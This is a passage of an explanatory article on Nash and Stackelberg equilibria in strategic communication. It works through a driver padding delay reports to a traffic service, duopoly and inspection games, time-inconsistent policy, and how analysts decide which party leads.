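# Who commits first in strategic communication: Nash and Stackelberg equilibria between a sender and a receiver

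## Senders, receivers and two kinds of equilibrium

In game theory, strategic communication is communication between parties whose interests differ. The sender knows a fact that bears on a decision, and the receiver has to make that decision without knowing the fact. A lobbyist briefing a legislator is a sender, and so is a dealer describing a used car. The sender wants a particular decision, so she has a reason to distort the truth. The receiver knows this and discounts what he hears, the sender anticipates the discount, and this reasoning has no obvious end.

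Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans, one for each party, that fit each other. If neither party can publicly commit to a plan, the right concept is Nash equilibrium. If one party publicly commits first and the other then responds, it is Stackelberg equilibrium. In *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria*, Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2015) proved that, for a standard version of the game with a continuously varying fact, the sender hides some information in every Nash equilibrium but reveals everything when she commits first.

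### A driver and a traffic service

A driver sits in a queue near her home and reports the delay to a navigation service. The service wants an accurate estimate, but the driver wants it a little high, because a high figure sends cars down other streets. This example is adapted from *Estimation with Strategic Sensors* (Farokhi, Teixeira and Langbort, 2014), which considers users of the traffic app Waze. One of the paper's examples is a retailer who understates travel times on nearby roads so that the app routes more traffic past the shop.

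The true delay is the *state* m, which only the driver observes. The service has a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible states before any report arrives. Suppose the service considers every delay between 0 and 30 minutes equally likely, and the driver knows this. She sends a *message* x, which might be a number, a word or silence. The service sees x and chooses an *action* u, here the estimate it publishes.

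Each player tries to minimize a *cost*. The service's cost is (m − u)², the squared error of the estimate. The driver's cost is (m + b − u)², where b is the *bias*, the gap between the action she wants and the action the service wants. If b = 3 and the true delay is 10 minutes, the driver would like to see 13 on the map. An estimate of 10 costs the service 0 and the driver 9, an estimate of 11 costs the service 1 and the driver 4, and an estimate of 13 costs the service 9 and the driver 0.

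Assuming that both players know b is a simplification. In the model of Farokhi and colleagues, the bias is random and only the sender knows its value. The sign convention for b varies across the literature. Sarıtaş and colleagues write the sender's cost as (m − u − b)², so a positive b means the sender wants a lower action than the receiver does.

The message x does not appear in either player's cost function. Economists call this *cheap talk*, meaning that messages are free to send and bind nobody. A job applicant who signals her ability by earning a degree is not engaging in cheap talk, because the degree takes effort.

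### Policies and best responses

A *policy* is a full plan. The driver's policy, σ, assigns a message to every possible delay, including those that do not occur today. The service's policy, ρ, assigns an estimate to every possible message, including those that never arrive. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) allows both plans to involve chance, so that a sender's plan gives a probability for each message in each state. A policy is *mixed* if it involves chance and *pure* otherwise.

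Two policies together determine what each player can expect to pay, averaged over the prior:

Jₛ(σ, ρ) = E[(m + b − u)²] for the sender,

Jᵣ(σ, ρ) = E[(m − u)²] for the receiver,

where x = σ(m) and u = ρ(x).

A player's *best response* is the policy that minimizes its expected cost given the other player's policy. Suppose the driver says "light" for any delay under 10 minutes and "heavy" for longer delays. When the cost is the squared error, the best estimate is the average of the delays still possible, so the service's best response is to publish 5 after "light" and 20 after "heavy".

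Suppose instead that the service publishes whatever number the driver sends. Her best response is to add 3. The service's best response is then to subtract 3, to which the driver's best response is to add 6. This sequence of best responses never reaches an equilibrium.

### Nash equilibrium: neither player commits

A pair of policies (σ, ρ) is a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other:

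Jₛ(σ, ρ) ≤ Jₛ(σ′, ρ) for every sender policy σ′,

Jᵣ(σ, ρ) ≤ Jᵣ(σ, ρ′) for every receiver policy ρ′.

Each line changes one policy and holds the other fixed. A driver who considers reporting differently takes how the service interprets reports as given, since nothing she does in private will change it.

Textbooks call this the simultaneous game, which is confusing because the driver speaks before the service acts. "Simultaneous" refers to the choice of policies. Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2017) explain in a footnote to *Dynamic Signaling Games with Quadratic Criteria under Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria* that the two players act one after the other, but neither announces a policy beforehand. Even if the service wrote its software a year ago, the game is still simultaneous if the driver cannot see how the software treats her report.

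Most work on communication uses a slightly stricter concept, *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which Wolitzky (2024) defines for this game in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course. After any message that the sender's policy can produce, the receiver's belief about the state must follow from the prior and that policy by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. After every message, even one the policy cannot produce, the receiver's action must be optimal given its belief.

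The second requirement rules out empty threats. Imagine a driver who reports "no delay" whatever she sees. The service ignores the report and publishes 15 minutes, the average under its prior, but its policy is to publish 500 minutes after any other message. Neither player gains by changing policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because delays never exceed 30 minutes and so 500 is not the best estimate under any belief. In cheap talk, the service can publish 15 after unexpected messages too, which gives a perfect Bayesian equilibrium with the same outcome. Beliefs about unexpected messages matter far more when messages are costly. Sobel shows that the freedom to choose those beliefs typically leaves a continuum of equilibrium outcomes in the standard signaling model.

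### Stackelberg equilibrium: one player leads

In a *Stackelberg* game one player, the leader, commits to a policy. The other, the follower, sees the policy and best-responds, and the leader chooses with that response in mind. Suppose the driver leads, and write β(σ) for the service's best response to σ. Her policy σ is part of a *sender-led* Stackelberg equilibrium if

Jₛ(σ, β(σ)) ≤ Jₛ(σ′, β(σ′)) for every sender policy σ′,

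where β(σ) satisfies Jᵣ(σ, β(σ)) ≤ Jᵣ(σ, ρ′) for every receiver policy ρ′.

In the sender's line of the Nash condition, the receiver's policy ρ is the same on both sides, whereas in the first line here it changes whenever the sender's policy does. Farokhi and colleagues make the same distinction between players in a Nash equilibrium, who fix their policies, and the sensor in their model, which works out its best policy on the assumption that the receiver will adjust.

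If the driver reports the true delay and the service publishes what she reports, the service's cost is 0 and hers is always 9. This honest pair of policies is not a Nash equilibrium, because her cost would drop to 0 if she added 3 while the service went on publishing her number. Under the Stackelberg condition, she has to announce that she adds 3, so the service subtracts it, the published figure is still the true delay, and her cost stays at 9. This change gains her nothing, but ruling out the others takes a full solution of the game.

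Leading requires *commitment*, meaning that the leader keeps to the announced policy even when breaking it would benefit it. A driver in a 10-minute queue would like to send whatever message the service interprets as 13 minutes. If she is free to do so, her earlier announcement was only cheap talk, so a sensible service ignores it and the players are back in the Nash game. The follower must also see the policy in order to respond to it.

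A sender who commits to a policy also fixes the meaning of her messages, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) point out in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In cheap talk, the word "heavy" means only what both sides expect it to mean, so if the service expects it to carry no information, the driver cannot make it informative.

The receiver can also lead. In a *receiver-led* game, the service announces how it will turn reports into estimates, and the driver then picks her best way of reporting. If α(ρ) is her best response to the service's rule ρ, the service's equilibrium rule satisfies Jᵣ(α(ρ), ρ) ≤ Jᵣ(α(ρ′), ρ′) for every ρ′.

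Wolitzky sorts economic models of communication by who can commit. Cheap talk has to satisfy an incentive condition for each player. If one player can commit, that player's condition no longer applies, so more outcomes become possible.

| Game | Who commits | Who must best-respond | Name in economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | nobody | both players | cheap talk |
| Sender-led | sender | receiver | Bayesian persuasion |
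| Receiver-led | receiver | sender | delegation, screening |

### When the follower is indifferent

The best response β(σ) may not be unique. A follower can have several best responses to the same policy, all equally good for the follower but very unequal for the leader. In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, and in a *weak* one, against the leader. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the strong version, as does most later work on persuasion.

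In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) consider a courtroom in which a prosecutor commits to an investigation and a judge then decides. The defendant is guilty with probability one quarter. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and is indifferent between life imprisonment and the death penalty. The prosecutor values a life sentence at 1, an acquittal at 0 and a death sentence at −1.

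Suppose the investigation leaves the judge certain of innocence half the time and exactly undecided the other half. When undecided, she is indifferent between all three verdicts. If she then always chooses life imprisonment, the prosecutor's expected payoff is 0.5. If she always chooses death, it is −0.5, so the prosecutor would do better to reveal nothing, which guarantees acquittal and a payoff of 0. The prosecutor's payoff from leading is therefore 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second, and every value in between occurs in some equilibrium.

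The usual defence of the favourable assumption is that a policy arbitrarily close to the leader's optimal one will often make the desired response strictly better for the follower. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) records this argument for games in which a defender commits to a way of guarding targets and an attacker responds. The argument works in a courtroom with one possible punishment, since slightly stronger evidence tips an undecided judge towards conviction. It fails when the judge can choose between prison and death and regards them as equivalent, because no evidence makes the judge prefer prison to death. Lipnowski and colleagues show that, with finitely many states and actions, the problem disappears if every action that is best at some belief is the only best action at some other belief. Almost all such games meet that condition.

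Even then, the optimal policy can be fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, studied finite leader-follower games with random payoffs. The leader's best attainable payoff is almost always the same under both tie-breaking rules, a result they credit to von Stengel and Zamir. But with probability one, the optimal commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable, where "unstable" means that the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. A leader who needs to randomize should therefore stop slightly short of the exact optimum. How far short depends on how carefully the leader expects the follower to respond, because very near the optimum even a slightly careless response can substantially reduce the leader's payoff.

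Tie-breaking matters little in the driver's game. Under squared error, the single best estimate is the average of the states that remain possible, so the service never faces a tie when it follows. Lipnowski and colleagues observe the same for any receiver whose payoff is strictly concave in an action that can vary continuously. When the service leads, the driver can face ties. Offered estimates of 5 and 20, she picks whichever is closer to m + 3, and she is indifferent only at a delay of exactly 9.5 minutes, which has probability zero under the prior. If delays came only in half-minute steps, that tie would have positive probability.

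### Where the two models come from

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the leader-follower idea in his 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, about industries in which one firm sets its output first and the others adjust. John Nash defined Nash equilibrium for games in general around 1950, though Antoine Augustin Cournot had applied the same idea to competing firms in 1838.

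Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, applied Nash equilibrium to communication between an informed sender and an uninformed receiver, and found that the sender reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. Nearly thirty years later, Kamenica and Gentzkow made the sender the leader. Their sender chooses a test or an investigation without knowing how it will come out, and the receiver sees both the choice and the result. They treat a sender who already knows everything but has committed to a disclosure rule, such as a school that adopts a coarse grading policy, as the same case. They look for the best set of beliefs that the sender can lead the receiver to hold.

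Engineers who work on sensors and control systems study the same order of moves, but call the sender an "encoder" and the receiver a "decoder". They usually say "Stackelberg" where economists say "persuasion". In 2014 Farokhi and colleagues wrote that the cheap talk literature had paid relatively little attention to the Stackelberg equilibrium.

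## What moving first is worth: the standard examples

The firms in Stackelberg's book have no private information, since each knows the demand for the product and both firms' costs. Any gain from leading therefore comes from commitment alone. The *value of commitment* is the leader's payoff minus its best Nash equilibrium payoff. Payoffs are profits or points, so higher is better, except where they are described as costs.

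### Two firms choosing output

Two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the market price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. For a given q₂, Firm 1's profit, q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. Likewise, Firm 2's best response to q₁ is (12 − q₁)/2.

The only Nash equilibrium is an output of 4 from each firm. The price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose firm 1 builds its plant first and firm 2 sees it. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will respond with (12 − q₁)/2, which leaves a price of (12 − q₁)/2 and a profit for firm 1 of q₁(12 − q₁)/2. That profit is highest at q₁ = 6. Firm 2 responds with 3, the price falls to 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. The value of commitment is 2. Firm 2 loses 7, while buyers get more of the product at a lower price.

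Firm 1's output of 6 is not a best response to firm 2's output of 3, because once firm 2 has settled on 3, firm 1 could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5. Firm 1 earns 18 as leader only because firm 2 has seen that it built a plant it cannot shrink.

### Committing to a mixture

*Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) illustrates commitment with a game in which each player has two actions. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

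| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top gives the row player 1 more than Bottom whatever the column player does, so she plays Top. He responds with Left, and she gets 2. Top and Left is the only Nash equilibrium.

If she commits to Bottom, he responds with Right and she gets 3. She can do better by committing to a mixture. If she plays Top with probability p, the column player expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so he is willing to play Right as long as p is at most one half. Her payoff when he plays Right is 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p. A 49% chance of Top gives her 3.49, and an even mix gives her 3.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour. If he breaks it against her, the even mix gives her only 1.5. She then has no best commitment, because she can improve on any p below one half by raising it slightly, but she can still get as close to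 3.5 as she likes.

The column player has to know the row player's probabilities but not which action she has drawn. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, distinguishes this from randomizing over which action to commit to. If she tossed a coin and showed him the result, he would respond to Top with Left and to Bottom with Right, and she would average 2.5. Announcing Bottom without committing to it would not work either, since she would gain 1 by playing Top instead.

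One can find the leader's best commitment in a game of this kind by searching, for each of the follower's actions, for the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best response, and then keeping the best of the results. Here, Left is a best response when p is at least one half, and the leader's best payoff in that range is 2, at p = 1. The leader's best payoff when the follower plays Right is 3.5. Each of these searches is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Computer scientists know of no comparably fast method for finding Nash equilibria of two-player games in general.

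The gain from mixing can be large even when the leader's behaviour hardly changes. Kroer (2022), in *Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games*, describes an inspector who wants to deter cheating. She loses 1 if she inspects an honest party, 10 if he cheats and she does not inspect, and 6 if he cheats and she does. The other party gains 1 if he cheats undetected, loses 9 if caught, and gets 0 if he is honest.

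In the Nash equilibrium she inspects one time in ten and he cheats one time in five, which leaves her with −2 and him with 0. If he cheated less often, she would have no reason to inspect. If she instead commits to inspecting one time in ten, she no longer needs a reason for each inspection. He is still indifferent between cheating and honesty, and if he chooses honesty, her payoff rises to −0.1. Inspecting slightly more often makes honesty strictly better for him. Security staff at Los Angeles International Airport adopted an algorithm based on this kind of commitment to decide where to put checkpoints and dog patrols.

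In a matrix game without ties, a leader can do better than her best Nash payoff only by committing to a mixed strategy. If her best commitment were a single action, the follower would strictly prefer one response to it. If another action gave her a higher payoff against that response, she could add a small probability of it without changing his response, and so earn more. Her single action must therefore be a best response to the follower's, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. The result appears in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016). Firm 1 gains by committing to a single output only because output varies continuously, so even a small change in the output firm 2 expects changes firm 2's response.

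### When leading cannot hurt

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The leader wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In the Nash equilibrium both choose at random with even odds, and the leader expects 0. If she has to commit to one side, the follower shows the other and she loses 1. If she can commit to the even mix, she again expects 0. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that in all such games with finitely many actions, a leader who can commit to a mix gets exactly her Nash payoff.

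The leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game if she can commit to any policy she could use in that game and the follower has exactly one best response to each policy.

To prove it, let U be the leader's payoff and take any Nash equilibrium (σ\*, ρ\*). The follower's policy ρ\* is a best response to σ\*, and since he has only one, ρ\* = β(σ\*). If the leader commits to σ\*, she therefore gets her Nash payoff, and her best commitment can only be as good or better:

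max over σ of U(σ, β(σ)) ≥ U(σ\*, β(σ\*)) = U(σ\*, ρ\*).

This result does not apply to a player who must commit to heads or tails, because her Nash policy is to toss a coin, which she cannot commit to. It applies to the driver in the traffic example if she can commit to any way of reporting, because the service never faces a tie. She then does at least as well by leading as in any cheap-talk equilibrium.

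When the follower has several best responses, ρ\* is still one of them, but he might choose another. If he breaks ties in the leader's favour, his choice is at least as good for her as ρ\*, and Kroer uses this to extend the proof.

If the follower breaks ties against the leader, she can end up with less than her best Nash payoff. For example, if she has only one action and he is indifferent between two responses, worth 1 and 0 to her, then her action and either response form a Nash equilibrium. Her best Nash payoff is 1, but she gets 0 if he breaks the tie against her.

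Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, compared the range of the leader's equilibrium payoffs with the range of her Nash payoffs in finite two-player games with mixed strategies. Her lowest and highest payoffs as leader are at least as high as her lowest and highest Nash payoffs, respectively. The same holds when the comparison is with correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. Two followers who see the leader's policy still have to play a game against each other, and that game may have several equilibria.

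### Who wants to lead

The theorem compares leading with moving simultaneously. It leaves open whether a player would rather lead or follow.

Suppose two firms with no costs sell similar products and compete on price. Each firm's sales are 12, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. A firm's best response to a rival's price p is 6 + p/4. In the simultaneous game, both charge 8 and earn 64. If firm 1 leads, it charges about 8.57 because it knows firm 2 will respond by raising its own price. Firm 2 raises its price only to about 8.14 and takes some of firm 1's customers. The leader earns 64.3 and the follower 66.3. Both earn more than in the simultaneous game, but the follower gains more, so each firm would rather follow.

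Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, studied symmetric two-player games with a single symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which a player who always best-responds does steadily better, or steadily worse, as the opponent's choice rises. He proved that the follower in such a game earns either more than the leader, as in the price example, or less than in the simultaneous game, as in the output example. Two identical firms will therefore both want to follow or both want to lead.

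Players who differ may be able to agree. Basar (1973), in *On the Relative Leadership Property of Stackelberg Strategies*, asked when they would, using a game in which two players push a point along a line for one unit of time. The point starts at x₀ and ends at x₁. The players' costs, which they want to keep low, are

J₁ = ½c₁x₁² + (1/2cₚ)∫u₁² dt,

J₂ = ½c₂x₁² + (1/2cₑ)∫u₂² dt,

where u₁ and u₂ measure how hard they push. A player with a positive c₁ or c₂ wants the point to end near zero, and one with a negative value wants it far away. Larger values of cₚ and cₑ make pushing cheaper. Basar found three possible outcomes, depending on these four numbers. The table gives one example of each, with costs in multiples of x₀².

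| Outcome | c₁, c₂, cₚ, cₑ | Player 1's cost: leading, following | Player 2's cost: leading, following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | 1, −1, 1, 0.5 | 0.400, 0.326 | −0.143, −0.040 |
| Nonconcurrent | 1, −1, 0.2, 0.8 | 2.08, 2.11 | −0.78, −0.07 |
| Stalemate | −1, −1, ⅓, ⅓ | −4.5, −12 | −4.5, −12 |

In the concurrent case, player 1 is a pursuer, player 2 is an evader, and both want the evader to lead. When the evader commits first, it runs less hard than in the Nash equilibrium, the pursuer chases less hard in response, and both save effort. The pursuer's cost falls from 0.444 in the Nash equilibrium to 0.326. If the pursuer led, it would commit to a harder chase, and the evader would be worse off than in the Nash equilibrium.

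In the nonconcurrent case each player wants to lead. Basar expected the player who computes faster to announce a policy first. But if the slower player doesn't know about that announcement, both may act as leaders, and the result is not an equilibrium. In quantity competition, for example, if both firms act as leaders and build plants for an output of 6, total output is 12, the price is 0 and neither earns anything.

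A stalemate arises when each player would rather follow. In Basar's example, both players want a point to end far from zero, and they push it in the same direction. In the Nash equilibrium, each pushes with a force equal to x₀. A leader triples that force, which encourages the follower to double his. Both do better than under Nash, but the leader makes more of the extra effort. Basar thought the players would have to bargain over who goes first, but he left open what kind of bargaining would settle it.

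### Plans that the leader would like to revise

Firm 1 would like to cut its output from 6 to 4.5, but this does no harm if its plant is already built. Suppose instead that firm 1 only announces an output of 6, and that firm 2 builds its plant before firm 1 produces anything. Firm 2 knows that firm 1 will choose its best response to whatever firm 2 builds, so it builds for 6. Because firm 1 did not bind itself, it becomes the follower, producing 3 and earning 9.

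A plan is *time-inconsistent* if the player who chose it as the best plan at the start would later want to depart from it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this affects much of economic policy. One of their models concerns inflation, and a simple numerical version needs only two periods.

In the first period, workers and employers agree on wages, based on the inflation rate e they expect. In the second, the government chooses the actual inflation rate x. Unemployment is 5 + e − x percent, so it falls below 5 percent only if inflation is higher than people expected. Everyone, including the government, wants to minimize x² plus the square of unemployment.

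- If the government can commit, people expect whatever it has promised, and unemployment is 5 regardless. The best promise is zero inflation, for a total of 25.
- Once people have set wages on the expectation of zero inflation, the government would prefer to choose 2.5. Unemployment would fall to 2.5 and the total to 12.5.
- If the government can't commit, people see this coming. For any expected rate e, the government will choose (5 + e)/2, so the only expectation that proves correct is 5. Inflation and unemployment are both 5, and the total is 50.

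Everyone in this example has the same goal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences emphasizes in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) that the inconsistency does not depend on a conflict between government and citizens, or on surprises that policymakers must react to.

Kydland and Prescott located the source of the problem with a little calculus. Let S be social welfare, π₂ the government's second-period policy, and x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions in the two periods. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how those decisions depend on policy, and X₂ also depends on x₁. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ sets

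∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that chooses the whole plan at the start includes a further term on the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term captures how the policy people expect tomorrow changes what they do today. By the second period they have already made those decisions, so a government that chooses again leaves the term out. The two choices agree only if the term is zero, which happens when people do not react in advance or when their reaction has no net effect on welfare.

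Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. Suppose society is best off if nobody builds houses there, but levees are worth their cost once the houses exist. A government that could bind itself never to build levees would keep people away. Without that commitment, people build because they know the government will protect them later. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building on the plain would solve the problem. For inflation, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the central bank reforms that many countries began in the early 1990s to this line of research.

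Engineers ran into the same difficulty in games where the leader acts over many stages. Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, studied games in which the leader's best plan violates the *principle of optimality*, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever point it has reached. They proposed a *feedback Stackelberg* solution, in which the leader commits for only one stage at a time and so has no earlier promise that it would later want to break.

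This removes the inconsistency but can also remove the advantage of leading. Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985), in *The 'Feedback-Stackelberg' solution in a model of capitalism*, recall an example in which a stage-by-stage leader need not do better than in the corresponding Nash game. The theorem on the leader's payoff does not rule this out, because its proof lets the leader commit to her entire Nash policy, while a stage-by-stage leader can commit only to her current move.

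## Deciding who leads: a published goal and a published rule

In the quantity game, the leader is easy to identify because it builds its plant first. In communication, the analyst has to find out whose policy responds to whose, because the driver reports before the service publishes in the Nash, sender-led and receiver-led games alike.

The sender leads if she can predict how the receiver would respond to any policy she might adopt, if the receiver knows or can estimate her policy and adjusts to it, and if she cannot switch policies unnoticed after seeing the state.

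### Predicting the response

The driver can predict the service's response only if she knows its goal and its prior. Under her plan to say "light" for delays under 10 minutes and "heavy" for longer ones, the service publishes 20 after "heavy" if it has its original goal and prior. If it instead believes that delays never exceed 20 minutes, it will publish 15. If its goal is never to understate a delay, it will publish 30. A driver who cannot tell these cases apart cannot take the response into account when she chooses a policy, even if the service does respond to it.

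A driver who leads need not share the traffic service's prior, as long as she knows it. *Binary Signaling under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Game* (Sarıtaş, Gezici and Yüksel, 2018) studies a transmitter and a receiver who may disagree about which of two hypotheses is more likely. When the transmitter leads, it knows the receiver's priors and costs. In a later version of the work, *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game* (2019), the receiver knows the transmitter's policy and signals but not its costs or priors. A traffic service can therefore follow if it knows how a driver reports, even if it doesn't know why she exaggerates.

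Farokhi and colleagues base their argument for sender leadership on the receiver's goal. Waze users know that the system aims for accurate travel times, so the researchers consider it justified to treat them as leaders, who know that the receiver minimizes its error "given their strategies". This shows that drivers can predict how Waze would respond to policies it knew about, but does not show that Waze knows them.

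### Why a public goal is not enough

Crawford and Sobel's model shows why a published goal has to be distinguished from a published rule. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Approach to Strategic Communication as a Hierarchical Game* that everything in the model except the state is common knowledge. The sender knows the receiver's payoff and prior, and can work out the receiver's best response to any policy. But neither player leads, because neither commits to a policy first.

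For example, suppose a driver wants the published estimate to be 2 minutes too high, so b = 2. The service expects her to pad her reports by 2 minutes, so its software subtracts 2. She decides to report honestly from today, because the service would publish her figures unchanged if it knew they were honest. But the service can't see her decision, so it keeps subtracting 2. When she honestly reports a 10-minute delay, the map shows 8 instead of the 12 she wants, and her cost is (12 − 8)² = 16. If she reports 14, the map shows 12 and her cost is 0.

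The service is no leader either. Its software is hidden, so if it stopped subtracting, no driver would know to change her reports.

### Adjusting to the sender's policy

Models of persuasion, such as the one in *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (2026), assume that the receiver sees the sender's policy. Outside a model, the analyst has to ask how the receiver would learn the policy.

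A sender can lead without announcing its rule. *Hierarchical Multi-stage Gaussian Signaling Games* (Sayin, Akyol and Başar, 2016) describes an industrial system in which an attacker has taken over the controller. The defenders have detected the intrusion and worked out what the attacker wants, but need time to shut him out. Meanwhile, without telling him, they switch the sensors to outputs designed in advance to limit the damage. The paper still treats the defenders as leaders, because an attacker with access to the system can notice the switch and work out how the sensors now construct their outputs. This is plausible for a capable attacker. But an attacker who misses the switch will keep interpreting the outputs in the old way, and the defenders' design may then be the wrong one because it assumes that he adjusts.

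A platform can also estimate the drivers' reporting policy from data. If every delay from 0 to 30 minutes is equally likely, honest reports average 15. If the reports average 17, the platform might conclude that drivers are adding 2 minutes. But roadworks that lengthened the true delays by 2 minutes would produce the same average, so the platform needs an independent measurement, such as the recorded speeds of a few cars, to tell the two apart. The model of Farokhi and colleagues includes a noisy but honest second source, though their receiver already knows the sender's policy and uses the second source only to improve its estimate of the state.

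The platform must also adjust quickly enough. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, give the example of a spam filter. If the operator leaves the filter unchanged for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past the current version, so the operator leads. If the operator retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, spammers do best to write emails that will get through after the filter has adapted to them, so the spammers lead.

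The slower side is therefore the leader. The faster side has time to settle on its best response between two moves of the slower side, so the slower side can choose with that response in mind. The general results of Zrnic and colleagues apply only when there is a large gap between the two speeds, so they don't establish who leads when both sides adapt at about the same pace.

Their model treats everyone who responds to the platform as a single player. They cite a case in which ride-hailing drivers logged off together, waited for the shortage to raise fares, and logged back in. Drivers who act together can lead like this, but a lone driver usually can't. Suppose a traffic service subtracts the average padding of 10,000 drivers from every report. If one driver pads by 2 extra minutes, the average rises by only 0.0002 minutes, so she gets nearly the whole benefit. Every driver then has a reason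 to pad by 2 minutes more than the average. The service tracks the drivers' policy as a group, but each driver is still playing a Nash game. This would change if the service estimated each driver's padding separately.

### Keeping the sender to her policy

A receiver who knows the sender's usual policy can still be fooled if the sender departs from it after seeing the state. Akyol and colleagues regard this lack of commitment as the main feature of the Crawford-Sobel model, where the sender decides how to report after she learns the state.

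Sometimes the law prevents this. In the main example of Kamenica and Gentzkow, a prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. Sometimes the protection is technical, as with a sensor whose programming nobody can alter while it operates. Sayin and colleagues go further and deny their sensors access to the actual state, because an attacker who broke into the sensors as well could otherwise read it.

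Reputation is weaker protection against a sender who breaks its commitment. *On The Role of Social Identity in the Market for (Mis)information* (2022) treats a news agency as committed to its reporting style because an openly partisan outlet that changed its stance would risk its credibility with its readers. This argument is reasonable for the outlet's general slant but less convincing for a single story, because readers are unlikely to notice if the agency shades the facts a little more than usual. Similarly, a traffic service that checks reports against measured delays can detect a driver's habit of false reporting over a month, but it may well miss one false report.

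Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, split the usual assumption of commitment into parts, which makes it easier to check:

- the receiver knows exactly how the sender gathers her information;
- the sender discloses everything she finds;
- she cannot fabricate or misreport a result.

A drug company that applies for approval may satisfy only the last of these. The regulator can verify the trials in the application but does not know how many others the company ran and left out. Arieli and Stewart prove that, under certain conditions, such a sender can still do as well as one with full commitment. A missing part is therefore a reason to examine the game more closely, but does not by itself rule out the leader's payoff.

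### What the platform publishes

When a platform publishes a fixed rule for which action will follow each message, it is the leader, and the people who report to it adapt to the rule. It is the follower if it instead publishes a goal and fits its response to the reports it gets.

The driver who wants the estimate to be 2 minutes too high shows how much depends on this. Let her pad every report by k minutes, and let the service subtract c minutes from every report. The published estimate is then m + k − c, and the costs are

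(2 − k + c)² for the driver,

(k − c)² for the service.

Suppose the service publishes the rule "estimate equals report", which fixes c at 0. The driver's best response is k = 2. A 10-minute delay then appears on the map as 12 minutes, so her cost is 0 and the service's is 4.

Now suppose the service publishes only the goal "smallest squared error" and has correctly estimated her padding. Its best response is c = k. The map then shows 10 whether she pads by 2 minutes, by 4 or not at all, so padding gains her nothing.

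| Driver's padding | Rule "estimate equals report": driver's cost, service's cost | Goal "smallest squared error", padding known: driver's cost, service's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 2 minutes | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| 4 minutes | 4, 16 | 4, 0 |

Suppose the service announces that it will always subtract 2 minutes. The driver would then pad by 4, and the map would again show 12. As long as she can send any number, subtracting a constant doesn't help a service that leads, just as padding by a constant doesn't help a driver who leads, because whoever follows cancels the shift. A service that leads can do better with other kinds of rules, such as offering only a few possible estimates.

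If nobody leads, both best responses have to hold at once. The service needs c = k and the driver needs k = c + 2, and these can't both be true, so no Nash equilibrium consists of constant padding and a constant correction. This is why the sequence of best responses in the driver's game never ended.

A published formula may not be a rule in the sense used here, which requires the action after each message to stay the same whatever policy the senders adopt. Some platforms publish a formula but change it whenever the reports shift, so their informants face a receiver that adjusts, just as if it had published only a goal. The same is true of a formula such as "report minus last month's average padding". Its wording never changes, but the estimate that follows a given report depends on how drivers have been reporting.

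Conversely, a service may state a goal but write its software once and never update it. Drivers who experiment will discover that a report of 15 puts 15 on the map, and will pad their reports accordingly. By leaving its rule fixed, the service has become the leader. The drivers are best responding to that rule, but the outcome is not a receiver-led Stackelberg equilibrium, because the service did not choose the rule with their response in mind.

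Drivers who know the rule don't need to know the service's goal or prior, because the rule determines what each report will produce. This is another reason not to infer leadership from predictability. A driver facing the rule "estimate equals report" can predict the service's action perfectly, but she is still the follower because nothing she does will change the rule.

### How researchers justify their choice of leader

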